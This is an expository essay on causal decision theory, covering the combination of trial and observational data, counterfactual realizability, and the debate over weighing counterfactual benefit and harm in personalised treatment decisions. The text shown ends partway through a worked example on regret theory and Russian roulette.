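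They did insist that inclination isn't just any piece of context, since conditioning on the wrong variable can bias a causal conclusion when a player combines records with experiments. Using the records reduced regret from 11 to 0.9. Distributional consistency justifies using them, because it implies that gamblers inclined to machine 1 should win as often when someone sends them there as when they go by themselves. The rival method did not get the records, and the first reviewer had asked why. The gap in regret therefore shows the value of using extra data correctly, but it doesn't show that a player needs counterfactuals to do so.

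Recording the inclination also helps with the gap that Newcomb's problem exposed in Dawid's account. Someone who feels a need for therapy can compare therapy with no therapy among people who feel the same need. If the decision to go reveals nothing beyond that inclination, it then adds no evidence about anxiety.

### Combining a trial with records

Researchers can find the expected outcome for each inclination by asking people what they would choose and then randomising them. With two treatments, they can often find it without asking. Dawid and Senn prove this, though versions of their theorem had appeared before.

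Suppose that records give the joint distribution of X and Y, with some people treated and some not, and that a trial gives the distribution of Y under X←1 and under X←0. Suppose also that imposing a treatment leaves the distribution of X* unchanged and that distributional consistency holds. Then, for every outcome y,

Pr(Y = y | X* = 1, X←1) = Pr(Y = y | X = 1)

Pr(Y = y | X* = 0, X←0) = Pr(Y = y | X = 0)

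Pr(Y = y | X* = 1, X←0) = [Pr(Y = y | X←0) − Pr(Y = y, X = 0)] / Pr(X = 1)

Pr(Y = y | X* = 0, X←1) = [Pr(Y = y | X←1) − Pr(Y = y, X = 1)] / Pr(X = 0),

where probabilities without an arrow come from the records.

The first two lines restate distributional consistency. To prove the third, divide the trial's untreated patients by what they were inclined to do:

Pr(Y = y | X←0) = Pr(Y = y | X* = 0, X←0) Pr(X* = 0) + Pr(Y = y | X* = 1, X←0) Pr(X* = 1).

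People in the records got the treatment they were inclined towards, so Pr(X* = 0) = Pr(X = 0) and Pr(X* = 1) = Pr(X = 1). By the second line of the theorem, the first product is Pr(Y = y | X = 0) Pr(X = 0), which equals Pr(Y = y, X = 0). Subtracting it and dividing by Pr(X = 1) gives the third line. Exchanging the treatments gives the fourth.

In the casino, the inspectors' 30% win rate on machine 2 is an average over gamblers inclined to that machine, who win on it 15% of the time, and gamblers inclined to the other, who win on it at rate r. Each group is half of the gamblers, so 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × r, and r = 0.45. In the severity example, the theorem gives the two rates missing from the records, 72% and 30%, without any data on severity.

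According to the reply to the NIPS reviewers, Pearl first called this algebra for two treatments an "algebraic trick" and later a "triumph of counterfactual analysis". Dawid and Senn's proof uses no potential outcomes, so the result can be derived without counterfactuals.

The argument works when the outcome Y takes any number of values, but it fails with three treatments. The trial's result for one treatment would then be an average over people with three different inclinations. The records give the result for only one of these groups, and a single equation can't determine the other two. Researchers would have to ask people about their inclinations before randomising them.

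### Patients who choose well

Dawid and Senn apply the theorem to an example by Scott Mueller and Pearl. A trial finds the familiar recovery rates, 49% with treatment and 21% without, for men and women alike. Among men who choose for themselves, the records show:

| Men | Recovered | Did not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the treatment | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Did not take it | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

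Men who want the treatment recover at a rate of 0.49 / 0.70 = 70% if they get it and (0.21 − 0.21) / 0.70 = 0 if they don't. Men who don't want it recover at a rate of 0.21 / 0.30 = 70% if untreated and (0.49 − 0.49) / 0.30 = 0 if treated. A doctor who knows what a man wants should therefore treat him only if he wants the treatment. This policy has an expected recovery rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 70%, compared with 49% from treating all the men and 21% from treating none.

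The women's records are different. Of all the women, 19% took the treatment and recovered, 51% took it and did not recover, 21% went without it and recovered, and 9% went without it and did not recover. The theorem gives these rates:

| Women | Share | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the treatment | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Do not want it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The doctor should recommend the treatment to all women, because following their inclinations would produce 40% recovery instead of 49%. Inclination is useful evidence for both sexes, but it changes the decision only for men.

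Dawid and Senn say that if the doctor doesn't know what a male patient wants, treating him is best and 49% is the highest recovery rate possible. This is true only of rules that impose a treatment. The doctor can also leave the choice to the patient, an action with its own outcome distribution, and the records put recovery under that action at 70%. Nobody has to measure X* for this, and the decision tree simply gains a third branch, F = idle. (How to weigh benefit against harm when the doctor must decide without knowing X* is a separate dispute.)

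The male figures lie at the very edge of what is possible. A probability can't be negative, so the theorem implies that

Pr(Y = y | X←x) ≥ Pr(Y = y, X = x).

For recovery with treatment, both sides are 0.49. If the trial had found 48%, the theorem would have implied that men who don't want the treatment would have a recovery rate of about −3% if treated. Sampling variation could cause a violation of this size. If neither chance nor bias explains a violation, Dawid and Senn take it as evidence that one of the theorem's assumptions is false.

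### What an experiment can sample

Researchers used to doubt that any experiment could produce data on E[Y(x) | X = x′]. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, wrote that no experiment could reproduce both the evidence and the action when they conflict, since nobody can both get a treatment and not get it. This is right if X = x′ means that the person received x′, but wrong if it means only that the person was about to receive it.

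In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) determine exactly which counterfactual distributions experiments can sample from. They call a distribution *realizable* if some sequence of physical steps, carried out on a single individual, yields a sample from it. They assume that an individual can go through each causal process only once. For example, an antidote may reverse a drug's effect, but the patient may have built up a tolerance, so a second test is in effect a test on a new patient.

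Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that, for an experimenter who can perform every manipulation a causal graph allows, a distribution is realizable exactly when the quantities in it, and everything that influences them, do not include the same variable under two different treatments.

| Quantities in the distribution | Realizable? |
|---|---|
| Inclination X and outcome Y(x) | Yes: note the inclination, then impose x |
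| Inclination X, outcome Y(x) and outcome Y under the person's own choice | No: requires two outcomes for one person |
| Y(1) and Y(0) | No, for any graph in which X affects Y |

Holland's fundamental problem appears in the last row, as a consequence of the assumption that nobody goes through the same process twice.

More surprisingly, a natural direct effect can be realizable. Suppose auditors want to know whether an automated system issues speeding tickets partly because of a car's colour. Colour may also affect speed, for instance because other drivers react differently to red cars. The natural direct effect compares the tickets for blue cars with the tickets that would result if the system saw red cars driven exactly as the blue ones were. The auditors can measure this by filming blue cars, recolouring them red in the footage and giving it to the system. No experiment could do the same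 in the drug example, because nobody can expose one part of a patient's body to the drug without exposing another.

Raghavan and Bareinboim also consider a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to award scholarships. Because applicants' names are the only clue to race in the files, researchers can send the two models the same file under different names. They can then observe the admission decision for one apparent race together with the scholarship decision for another. In their simulations, about half of the classifiers trained to satisfy standard interventional fairness measures still discriminated by a stricter measure based on these paired decisions.

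In both cases, the experimenters set a variable they can control, either the colour in the footage or the name on a file. Dawid could give each of these variables its own regime indicator. He would have to assume that the recoloured footage affects the system just as footage of a red car would, but Raghavan and Bareinboim must assume this too.

Their most elaborate strategy concerns a person who wants to limit their use of a social media platform, which may be exploiting the person's habits. Each evening the person uses either a phone or a desktop computer.

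| Strategy | Evenings within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow the inclination | 65% |
| Choose at random | 70% |
| Use the inclination as evidence | 75% |
| Also log in on a chosen device, see which advertisements appear, then choose | 80% |

Raghavan and Bareinboim object to treating the advertisements as mere context, and report that an algorithm that did so performed much worse. But the advertisements are a response to the person's first action, logging in, and the person sees them before taking a second. A doctor faces a problem of the same form when choosing a second drug after seeing how the patient responded to the first, and Dawid handles that problem with one regime indicator for each action.

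Pearl would place all these quantities on the third rung of his ladder. The results show that some third-rung quantities improve decisions and that experiments can measure them, which corrects the idea that nothing on that rung can be measured. The results don't justify using the pair of potential outcomes, because each measurable quantity describes what happens when someone acts on individuals about whom they already know something. The single-world graphs of Richardson and Robins already place the natural treatment X and the outcome Y(x) together in one world. Raghavan and Bareinboim's theorem shows that experiments still cannot measure the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0), to which Dawid objected in 2000.

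Later work has kept this boundary. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) presents a method for choosing which studies would best narrow down an unknown effect. Its candidates include a joint probability of the two potential outcomes, which no trial can measure but researchers may assume. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, let a player in a bandit problem choose "counterfactual" actions only where the player's stated experimental abilities make them possible. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, ask what else researchers can infer from data of this kind.

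### When inclination can guide a choice

An inclination can serve as evidence only if it exists and is settled before the action. A patient who arrives unconscious may have none. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest interrupting people just before they act and treating what they were about to do as their intention. This works well for slot machines, but asking patients what they would choose may lead them to reconsider.

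Pearl found a puzzle here, which he called the "paradox of inevitable regret". Suppose that every student who chooses school A fails an exam, as does every student who chooses school B, while half of the students assigned at random to each school pass. If the choosers split evenly, the theorem implies that students inclined to A would all pass at B, and students inclined to B would all pass at A. A student inclined to A who reads this and decides on B is now choosing B, and everyone who chose B failed.

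The solution is to keep X* fixed as the inclination the student had before seeing the data, formed in the same way as the inclinations of the students in the study. That inclination was towards A, so the data favour B. They don't cover preferences formed after reading them, because no student in the study had read them. The same problem would arise in the casino if many gamblers learned to play against their instincts and then treated the new habit as an instinct.

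The theorem needs two assumptions besides distributional consistency. People in the records must have received the treatment they wanted, which fails if some couldn't afford it or a hospital rationed it. The people in the trial, the people in the records and the person deciding must also have the same distribution of inclinations. Dawid and Senn call this last assumption "vital but highly questionable".

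It can fail without leaving any trace in the data. In the severity example, half of the patients in the records were going to get the drug. Suppose that most such patients refuse to join the trial, for fear of ending up without the drug, and make up only 20% of those who enrol. The trial would find 67.2% recovery with the drug and 54% without. A researcher who applied the theorem to these figures would conclude that patients who were going to get the drug would recover at a rate of 48% with or without it. The drug would appear useless for the patients whose doctors prescribe it, although it raises their recovery rate by 18 percentage points. None of the calculated probabilities would be negative, so the check on the assumptions would not detect the failure.

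Even very similar trials can enrol different people. In the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed noticeably from the start, and even those taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. Trials and medical records usually differ much more than this. Researchers who want to use inclinations can avoid having to match trials with medical records by asking each trial patient, before randomisation, which treatment they would choose.

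## Whether avoidable harm should count in a treatment decision

In Mueller and Pearl's example, men and women have the same trial results, with 49% recovering on the drug and 21% without it. Dawid and Senn would recommend the drug for both sexes if the doctor knows nothing else about the patient. Mueller and Pearl think men, unlike women, have a reason to hesitate, because the drug would kill some men who would otherwise have lived. Their view challenges Dawid's second premise, that the loss depends only on the outcome that occurs and perhaps on the action taken.

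### Benefit and harm as separate quantities

Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, contrast population-based decision making, which uses the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics, with personalised decision making, which aims at the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe the individual effect, so they propose looking at how often it is positive and how often it is negative. When the outcome is recovery, these are the probabilities of benefit (recovering only if treated) and harm (recovering only if untreated). The average treatment effect is the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm, so it can be small even when both are large.

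Mueller and Pearl's first example is a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain temporarily. They say everyone would want the drug if pain relief were its only effect. If it also saves some patients and kills others, people with mild pain would avoid it, while people in unbearable pain might accept the risk in the hope of being among those it saves.

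However, a patient who doesn't take the drug still has a 10% chance of dying. As far as the patient can tell, the drug relieves their pain without changing their risk of death, so on Dawid's rule they should take it in either case. His second premise lets a person count death after taking the drug as worse than death without it. But that penalty applies to every death after treatment, including deaths the drug didn't cause, so it would discourage people from taking the harmless drug just as much. A patient who accepts the harmless drug and refuses the other has to care about what would have happened otherwise.

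Mueller and Pearl also mention that someone whose relative took the drug and recovered may believe they are safe too. This reason fits Dawid's approach easily, because a relative's recovery is evidence that can change the person's own P_1.

In the main example, researchers have a trial and also records of what happened when people chose for themselves. Together these fix benefit and harm exactly:

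| Group | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% | 21% | 28% | 0% |
| Men | 49% | 21% | 49% | 21% |

The figures come from bounds that Jin Tian and Pearl published in 2000. In this case, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so they give a single value. All the harm occurs among the 30% of men who don't want the drug. When men and women are each grouped by whether they want the drug, this is the only group that does worse on it.

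Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man "faces a decision", though they do not say that he should refuse. People differ in how they weigh benefit against harm, and in their view the average effect of 28 points leaves out something a man may want to know. They add that policy makers can see the gain from giving the drug only to women, but they do not calculate how many fewer people would recover under that policy. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, treating everyone yields 980 recoveries and treating only the women yields 700.

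Their proposal is better used to show where research might help. If a test could pick out the men the drug would kill, doctors could withhold it from them, and 70% of men would recover instead of 49%. No test could raise the women's recovery rate above the 49% reached by treating them all, because the drug harms none of them. A hospital with money for one study should therefore look for a marker in men. In this example the hospital already has one, because a man's own inclination to take the drug separates those it helps from those it harms.

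Mueller and Pearl also want to change how researchers calculate the *number needed to treat*, a statistic doctors often use. It is the average number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Researchers calculate it as one divided by the average effect, which gives 1/0.28 = 3.6 for both men and women. Mueller and Pearl object that "prevent" is a counterfactual word, so the divisor should be the probability of benefit, which lowers the number for men to 1/0.49 = 2.0. They are right about the word, but a doctor who saw only the new figure would think the drug worked better in men. The net gain per patient is the same for both sexes, because the drug also kills one man for every 4.8 treated.

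### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, a machine learning paper, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) make a more general argument for counting harm. They consider algorithms that choose actions for people, such as drug doses or investments, and argue that an algorithm that chooses based only on outcomes cannot avoid doing harm.

Half of the patients in their example die if left untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, who live or die as they would have done anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, since half of the patients whom treatment 1 fails to cure survive regardless:

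| | Recover | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients but harms only 10%, because half of those it kills would have died of the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because any deaths under it are caused by the disease, not by the doctor's action.

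To express this preference, they start from the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. The comparison needs a default action, here no treatment. They then subtract a penalty from the person's ordinary utility U:

V = U − λ × harm,

where λ is the degree of harm aversion. An agent with λ = 0 accepts one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. An agent with λ = 2 requires three units of benefit for each unit of harm. Any positive λ favours treatment 1.

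Richens and colleagues prove that no adjustment to the outcome scores, such as scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, can safely replace counting harm in all circumstances. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and less expected harm. If an algorithm's objective depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, and the person's utility depends enough on the outcome, then some change in how outcomes come about would lead the algorithm to choose a strictly harmful action, even if it can learn from new data.

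For example, suppose the two treatments exchange mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Both recovery rates stay at 80%. The algorithm continues to penalize deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, so it still chooses treatment 1, even though treatment 1 is now the one that kills patients.

The theorem is correct, and it follows from defining harm by how potential outcomes are paired. An algorithm with a harm penalty also needs to know the pairing, but outcome data would not reveal the exchange to it either. From a trial alone, the harm of each treatment could be anything from 0 to 20%. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent already has a causal model that specifies the pairing.

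Doctors often learn whether a treatment has harmed patients by looking at more than survival. If patients on treatment 2 die of liver failure and patients on treatment 1 die of the original disease, doctors can record the cause of death as an outcome, and Dawid's loss L(y) can count death from liver failure as worse. That loss would penalise all of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills, including those who would have died anyway. It would not reproduce the harm penalty exactly, but it would favour treatment 1 without requiring knowledge of each patient's pair of potential outcomes.

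Their investment example is less convincing. Alice puts $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that subtracts λ times the variance from the expected return never makes the clever trade, and it cancels the investment once λ exceeds about 0.0032. Richens and colleagues blame this on the assistant's failure to separate losses it causes from losses the market causes. But the assistant cancels because it is more cautious than Alice. To someone with λ = 0.0032, her original investment is worth only 100 − 32 = 68 dollars, so with that attitude to risk she would not have invested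 if she could have kept her $80.

Their last example uses real trials of aripiprazole, a drug for psychosis. A model fitted to trial results puts the best dose at 19.3 mg a day, and a strong harm penalty (λ = 100) lowers it to 17.3 mg. Near the best dose, lowering the dose enough to lose 2% of the drug's effect removes 90% of the expected harm. These gains depend on the model's assumption that a patient's random error would have been the same at every dose. Dose trials can't test this assumption, just as aspirin trials couldn't.

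### Dawid and Senn's four criticisms

Dawid and Senn's *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* is a reply to Mueller and Pearl, whose proposal it calls "dangerously misguided" in the abstract. It criticises the proposal's philosophy, applicability, helpfulness and ethics.

The philosophical criticism is Dawid's old one, that the proposal relies on pairs of potential outcomes that may not exist and aren't needed to make a decision. This criticism won't persuade anyone who already accepts such pairs.

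A trial alone can determine the probabilities of benefit and harm exactly only if everyone or nobody recovers under one of the treatments, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs". If records are added, this must be true within each inclination group, as it is for both men and women in the invented data. Their doubt that trials and records describe similar people also applies here.

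Mueller and Pearl accept part of this. In a follow-up note, *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data* (2023), they observe that medical trials rarely report the two recovery rates separately. Trial patients are a selected group, and taking part may itself affect them, so researchers trust only the difference between the arms, hoping that these distortions cancel. Mueller and Pearl show that researchers can still combine this difference with the records to set limits on benefit and harm.

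For the women in the example, the drug's average effect of 28 points and the records are enough to show that it harms none of them. In the records, 19% of women took the drug and recovered, and 9% went without it and did not recover. Only these women could have benefited, so benefit is at most 28%. It can't be smaller than the average effect, so it is exactly 28% and harm is still zero. For the men, the same reasoning puts benefit between 28% and 58% and harm between 0 and 30%. This information no longer establishes the 21% harm rate that was meant to concern a man, and the drug may harm no men at all.

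Dawid and Senn say that benefit and harm have no bearing on which treatment to choose, because the choice depends only on the difference between them. This follows from premise 2, so by itself it can't persuade someone who rejects that premise. They also overlook the use of these quantities in deciding where to look for markers, which could help even a doctor who cares only about recovery.

The ethical criticism is the strongest, because it shows what happens to patients if a doctor acts on the proposal. Dawid and Senn consider a rule that allows treatment only if benefit is more than three times harm. Women pass, since 0.28 is more than 0. Men fail, since 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21 = 0.63. The doctor therefore leaves the men untreated, and their recovery rate falls from 49% to 21%. (One sentence in the preprint swaps the male figures, giving benefit as 0.21 and harm as 0.49. That can't be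 right for a drug that raises recovery by 28 points.)

Three is only an example, and Mueller and Pearl do not recommend it or any other ratio. For a doctor who weights harm w times as heavily as benefit, the net value of treating is

benefit − w × harm = 0.28 − (w − 1) × harm.

If w = 1, the decision depends only on the trial's 28-point difference. For the men, the value of treatment is positive as long as w is below 0.49/0.21 ≈ 2.3, so a doctor can be somewhat averse to harm and still treat every man. Any weight above 2.3 leaves the men untreated, and 280 more of every 1,000 die. Dawid and Senn's calculation is thus a fair objection to heavy weights in this example, but not to telling a man what the drug might do to him.

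### What "do no harm" asks of doctors

Defenders of a heavier weight on harm often appeal to the maxim "first, do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether it supports them. They separate two meanings of harm:

- *Counterfactual harm* occurs if a patient gets a treatment and has a worse outcome than the same patient would have had without it.
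- *Interventionist harm* occurs if a patient gets a treatment whose expected outcome, for people with the same relevant known characteristics, is worse than the expected outcome without it.

If the drug kills a man in Mueller and Pearl's male group, he suffers counterfactual harm. But if the doctor knew only that he was a man, there was no interventionist harm, since men do better on average with the drug. Experiments can show whether a treatment causes interventionist harm, because it is defined by comparing two averages.

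Sarvet and Stensrud disagree with Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang, who take the maxim to mean that withholding a drug from someone it would kill has greater utility than giving it to someone it would save. Each choice saves one life, so Sarvet and Stensrud see no obvious reason to value them differently. The asymmetry comes from treating a death the doctor causes as worse than one the doctor fails to prevent.

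In a standard textbook of medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, by contrast, a doctor who exposes patients to risk does wrong by departing from a standard of due care. Modern medicine often accepts a new treatment when trials show that its average results are no worse than those of the old one. Such a treatment could kill some patients whom the old one would have saved and still be accepted, as long as it saved as many others. A doctor who prescribes it has met the standard of care, so the duty to do no harm cannot simply be a duty to avoid counterfactual harm.

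The maxim's history doesn't help its defenders either. *The Application Matters* (2026), a blog post by Gelman's co-author on *Russian roulette*, reports that the phrase is not in the Hippocratic Oath and probably goes back to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. Louis Lasagna, a physician who helped rethink the Oath in the twentieth century, pointed out that only inert remedies are sure to do no harm, so a doctor who took the advice literally would deny everyone important treatment. The Hippocratic writings do tell physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm", but according to the post this is a professional commitment to each patient, not a formula for weighing outcomes.

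A weight on counterfactual harm could still be right, but it needs its own defence. Philosophers disagree about whether harm is counterfactual. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes the counterfactual account from a temporal one, on which people suffer harm if they are worse off than before, and a non-comparative one, on which they suffer harm if they are badly off. On either of the latter accounts, a doctor can judge harm from a patient's actual condition before and after treatment. Dawid's approach can include that harm in the loss, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues is then no objection to his approach.

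Sarvet and Stensrud make a similar point about American malpractice law, where courts ask whether a patient would have avoided the injury "but for" the doctor's action. On one interpretation, a doctor is liable only if it was certain at the time of treatment that the patient would die if treated and survive if not. This means the probability of death was 1 with treatment and 0 without it, so a court could replace the counterfactual with two predictions.

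The equivalence depends on certainty, though, and civil courts commonly ask only whether something is more likely than not. Suppose that 60% of patients die with a treatment and 40% die without it. Among treated patients who died, the share who would otherwise have lived could be anything from a third to all of them, so the two death rates aren't enough to determine whether it is more than half. The law may therefore need counterfactuals when it judges past treatment, which is a question about the causes of effects. It doesn't follow that a doctor needs them when choosing a treatment.

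Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but their warnings are mostly about the counterfactual one. They warn that if policy makers adopt it and the outcome is death, then "in general, more people will die". This is because a doctor who follows any goal other than minimising expected deaths will sometimes choose a treatment with more expected deaths. They add that no patient would ever learn whether the decision had served them well by the counterfactual standard, because that would require knowing both potential outcomes.

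They also point out that a doctor who gives extra weight to harm often can't tell whether to treat. Suppose a doctor weights harm three times as heavily as benefit and has only the trial data, which show that treatment harms between 0 and 21% of patients. If not treating scores 0, treating scores between 0.28 (no harm) and −0.14 (the most harm). Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest minimising the largest possible regret, which means treating, since the doctor could then lose at most 0.14, compared with 0.28 by not treating. A doctor who instead picks the action with the best worst case would not treat. The two doctors have the same data and values, and a larger trial would not resolve their disagreement. A doctor who looks only at the expected outcome doesn't have to choose between these rules.

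### When the two analyses agree

Mueller and Pearl replied in a commentary that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". They again used the male group as their example. The trial shows that the drug helps men on average, but a counterfactual analysis shows that it kills 21% of them. Someone who looks only at average effects would miss this harm.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that this comparison is unfair. The counterfactual analysis uses both the trial and the records, while the other analysis uses only the trial. With both sources, a doctor can work out death rates for men who want the drug and men who don't:

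| Men | Change in death rate if treated |
|---|---|
| All | −28 points |
| Want the drug | −70 points |
| Do not want it | +70 points |

The last row is interventionist harm, and it identifies the men who should not take the drug. The figure of 21% identifies nobody.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this is no coincidence. When the trial and the records can properly be combined, the data show that there is some counterfactual harm exactly when they show interventionist harm in at least one inclination group. The reason is the same as in the blood test example, where the drug had to harm some carriers because their recovery rate fell, but need not have harmed any non-carrier. For the men, the smallest possible harm is therefore

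0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21.

This sum is above zero only if the drug raises the death rate in one of the groups. Among the women, the drug lowers the death rate by 27 percentage points in those who want it and by 30 in those who don't, so the smallest possible harm is zero.

They also prove that whenever the data determine the exact amount of harm and that amount is positive, as in the men's case, each inclination group contains either nobody whom the drug could benefit or nobody whom it could harm. A doctor who knows what a man wants therefore doesn't need to weigh benefit against harm, and doctors with w = 1 and w = 100 would treat the same men. Mueller and Pearl chose this example to show the value of counterfactuals, but preferences about harm make no difference in it if the doctor asks the patient what he wants.

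The agreement is about what data can detect, not how much harm there may be. Suppose inclination were irrelevant, and 49% of men recovered with the drug and 21% without it, whether or not they wanted it. Neither analysis would detect harm, yet the drug might still kill up to 21% of all men, who would have lived without it. A doctor who weights harm heavily might refuse to prescribe it, while Dawid would prescribe it to everyone. Sarvet and Stensrud limit their claim to uncontroversial settings, which would exclude this one.

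### A dispute about values

Part of the disagreement would disappear with better data. Anyone who can record inclinations, markers or causes of death will find that the people a drug helps become easier to separate from those it harms, and there is less left to weigh. What remains can be seen by granting Mueller and Pearl every fact they could want. Suppose a doctor knows the men's figures exactly but can't ask anyone what he wants. For 1,000 men, the choices are:

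| | Recover | Die, but would have lived under the other choice | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 490 | 210 | 300 |
| Treat no one | 210 | 490 | 300 |

Dawid would dispute whether the middle column refers to anything real when the outcome depends on chance. Even if he accepted it, he would still treat everyone, and a doctor with a weight of three would still treat no one. They would agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether each of the 210 deaths that follow from treating is more than twice as bad as each of the 490 that follow from not treating, which no trial or set of records can answer.

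The case for counting harms a treatment causes as worse than harms it fails to prevent is that people are more responsible for what they do than for what they let happen. Richens and colleagues cite the philosopher W. D. Ross for the view that a doctor's duty not to harm comes before the duty to benefit. *The Application Matters* quotes Koch and co-authors, who think a physician may reasonably prefer standard care for this reason. They add that a utility function represents the decision-maker's preferences, which are subjective and depend on the context.

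This makes the decision depend on which action counts as the default. Both columns of deaths are avoidable, and the 210 count as harm only because the comparison starts from no treatment. If the drug were already standard care, stopping it would save 210 men and kill 490, so a doctor with a weight of three would keep prescribing it, even though the same doctor would refuse to introduce it on the same figures. Someone who believes that actions are worse than omissions can accept this, but it is hard to explain to a patient who wants to know which choice gives him a better chance of living.

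Before treatment, the man does not know which column he belongs to. If he only wants to survive, the drug raises his chance from 21% to 49%, and a rule that protects him from being one of the 210 makes him more likely to be one of the 490. He might prefer dying of the disease to dying of the drug, and Dawid has not proved that this is a mistake. But a doctor who applied a weight of three to everyone would impose that preference on men who don't share it. *The Application Matters* argues similarly from medical ethics that statisticians should estimate benefits and risks and leave the trade-off to the patient.

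A patient who cares about avoidable harm may still find that preference hard to follow. Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in a reply also titled *Counterfactual harm*, show that when three treatments are compared in pairs, A can be less harmful than B, B less harmful than C, and C less harmful than A.

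## Whether preferences over unchosen outcomes are coherent

Someone who prefers treatment A to B, B to C, and C to A can be made to lose money, whatever they value. If they have C, they will pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more to swap A for C, so they end up where they started with less money. Economists call this a *money pump*. Sawant and Stensrud found such a cycle when they ranked treatments by how often each does harm. Gelman and Mikhaeil warn more generally that any utility that depends on unrealised outcomes can lead to incoherent decisions. If such utilities always did, Dawid would hardly need to defend his second premise, that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome that follows, because rejecting it would be incoherent.

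Utility is loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. A standard utility has the form u(x; y_x), where x is the action and y_x is the outcome that follows it. A *counterfactual utility* has the form u(x; y0, y1), so it can also depend on the outcome the other action would have brought. The expected utility of action x is then

Σ_y0 Σ_y1 u(x; y0, y1) p(y1, y0).

Unlike Dawid's expected loss, this sum can depend on how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired.

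### Regret theory

Economists used utilities that depend on unchosen outcomes long before statisticians did. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, David Bell (1982) suggested that people sometimes seem to violate expected utility theory because they care about more than money. A person may regret a decision after learning that another option would have turned out better, and some people will give up money to avoid that regret. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year.

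The standard example is a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In a version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference implies u(3000) > 0.8 u(4000). The second implies 0.25 u(3000) < 0.2 u(4000), or u(3000) < 0.8 u(4000), so no standard utility for money fits both choices.

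These people violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's *independence* axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries. The 25% and 20% chances are the original options, each combined with a three-in-four risk of getting nothing.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that a formula of Bell's fits both choices:

u(x; y0, y1) = y_x + f(y_x − y_{1−x}), with f(r) = 1 − exp(−λr).

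The function f adds a little when the chosen option beats the other and subtracts much more when it loses. If the two lotteries are independent and λ = 0.003, the expected utilities are:

| Choice | $4,000 option | $3,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain | 1,580 | 2,985 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 or 25% chance of $3,000 | −820 | −23,664 |

Someone who turns down the certain $3,000 and wins nothing knows exactly what they missed. When both options are long shots, missing $4,000 causes more regret than missing $3,000. But even the smallest λ that reproduces both choices (about 0.0023) makes missing $4,000 feel like losing over $10,000, which is hard to believe of ordinary people. Still, the formula shows that a utility with regret can explain choices that no standard utility for money can.

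### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil test the "do no harm" principle on a choice between two games of Russian roulette. The player dies with probability 1/6 in the current game and 1/7 in the new one. Switching counts −1 if it kills someone and +0.5 if it saves someone. In the terms of the previous section, harm has weight w = 2.

If each player has a fixed outcome in each game, and the two outcomes are independent, there are four kinds of player:

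| The player would | Probability | Utility of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Live in both games | 30/42 | 0 |
| Live only in the new game | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Live only in the current game | 5/42 | −1 |
| Die in both games | 1/42 | 0 |

The expected utility of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player should stay with the more dangerous game. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this makes no sense, and most people would agree.

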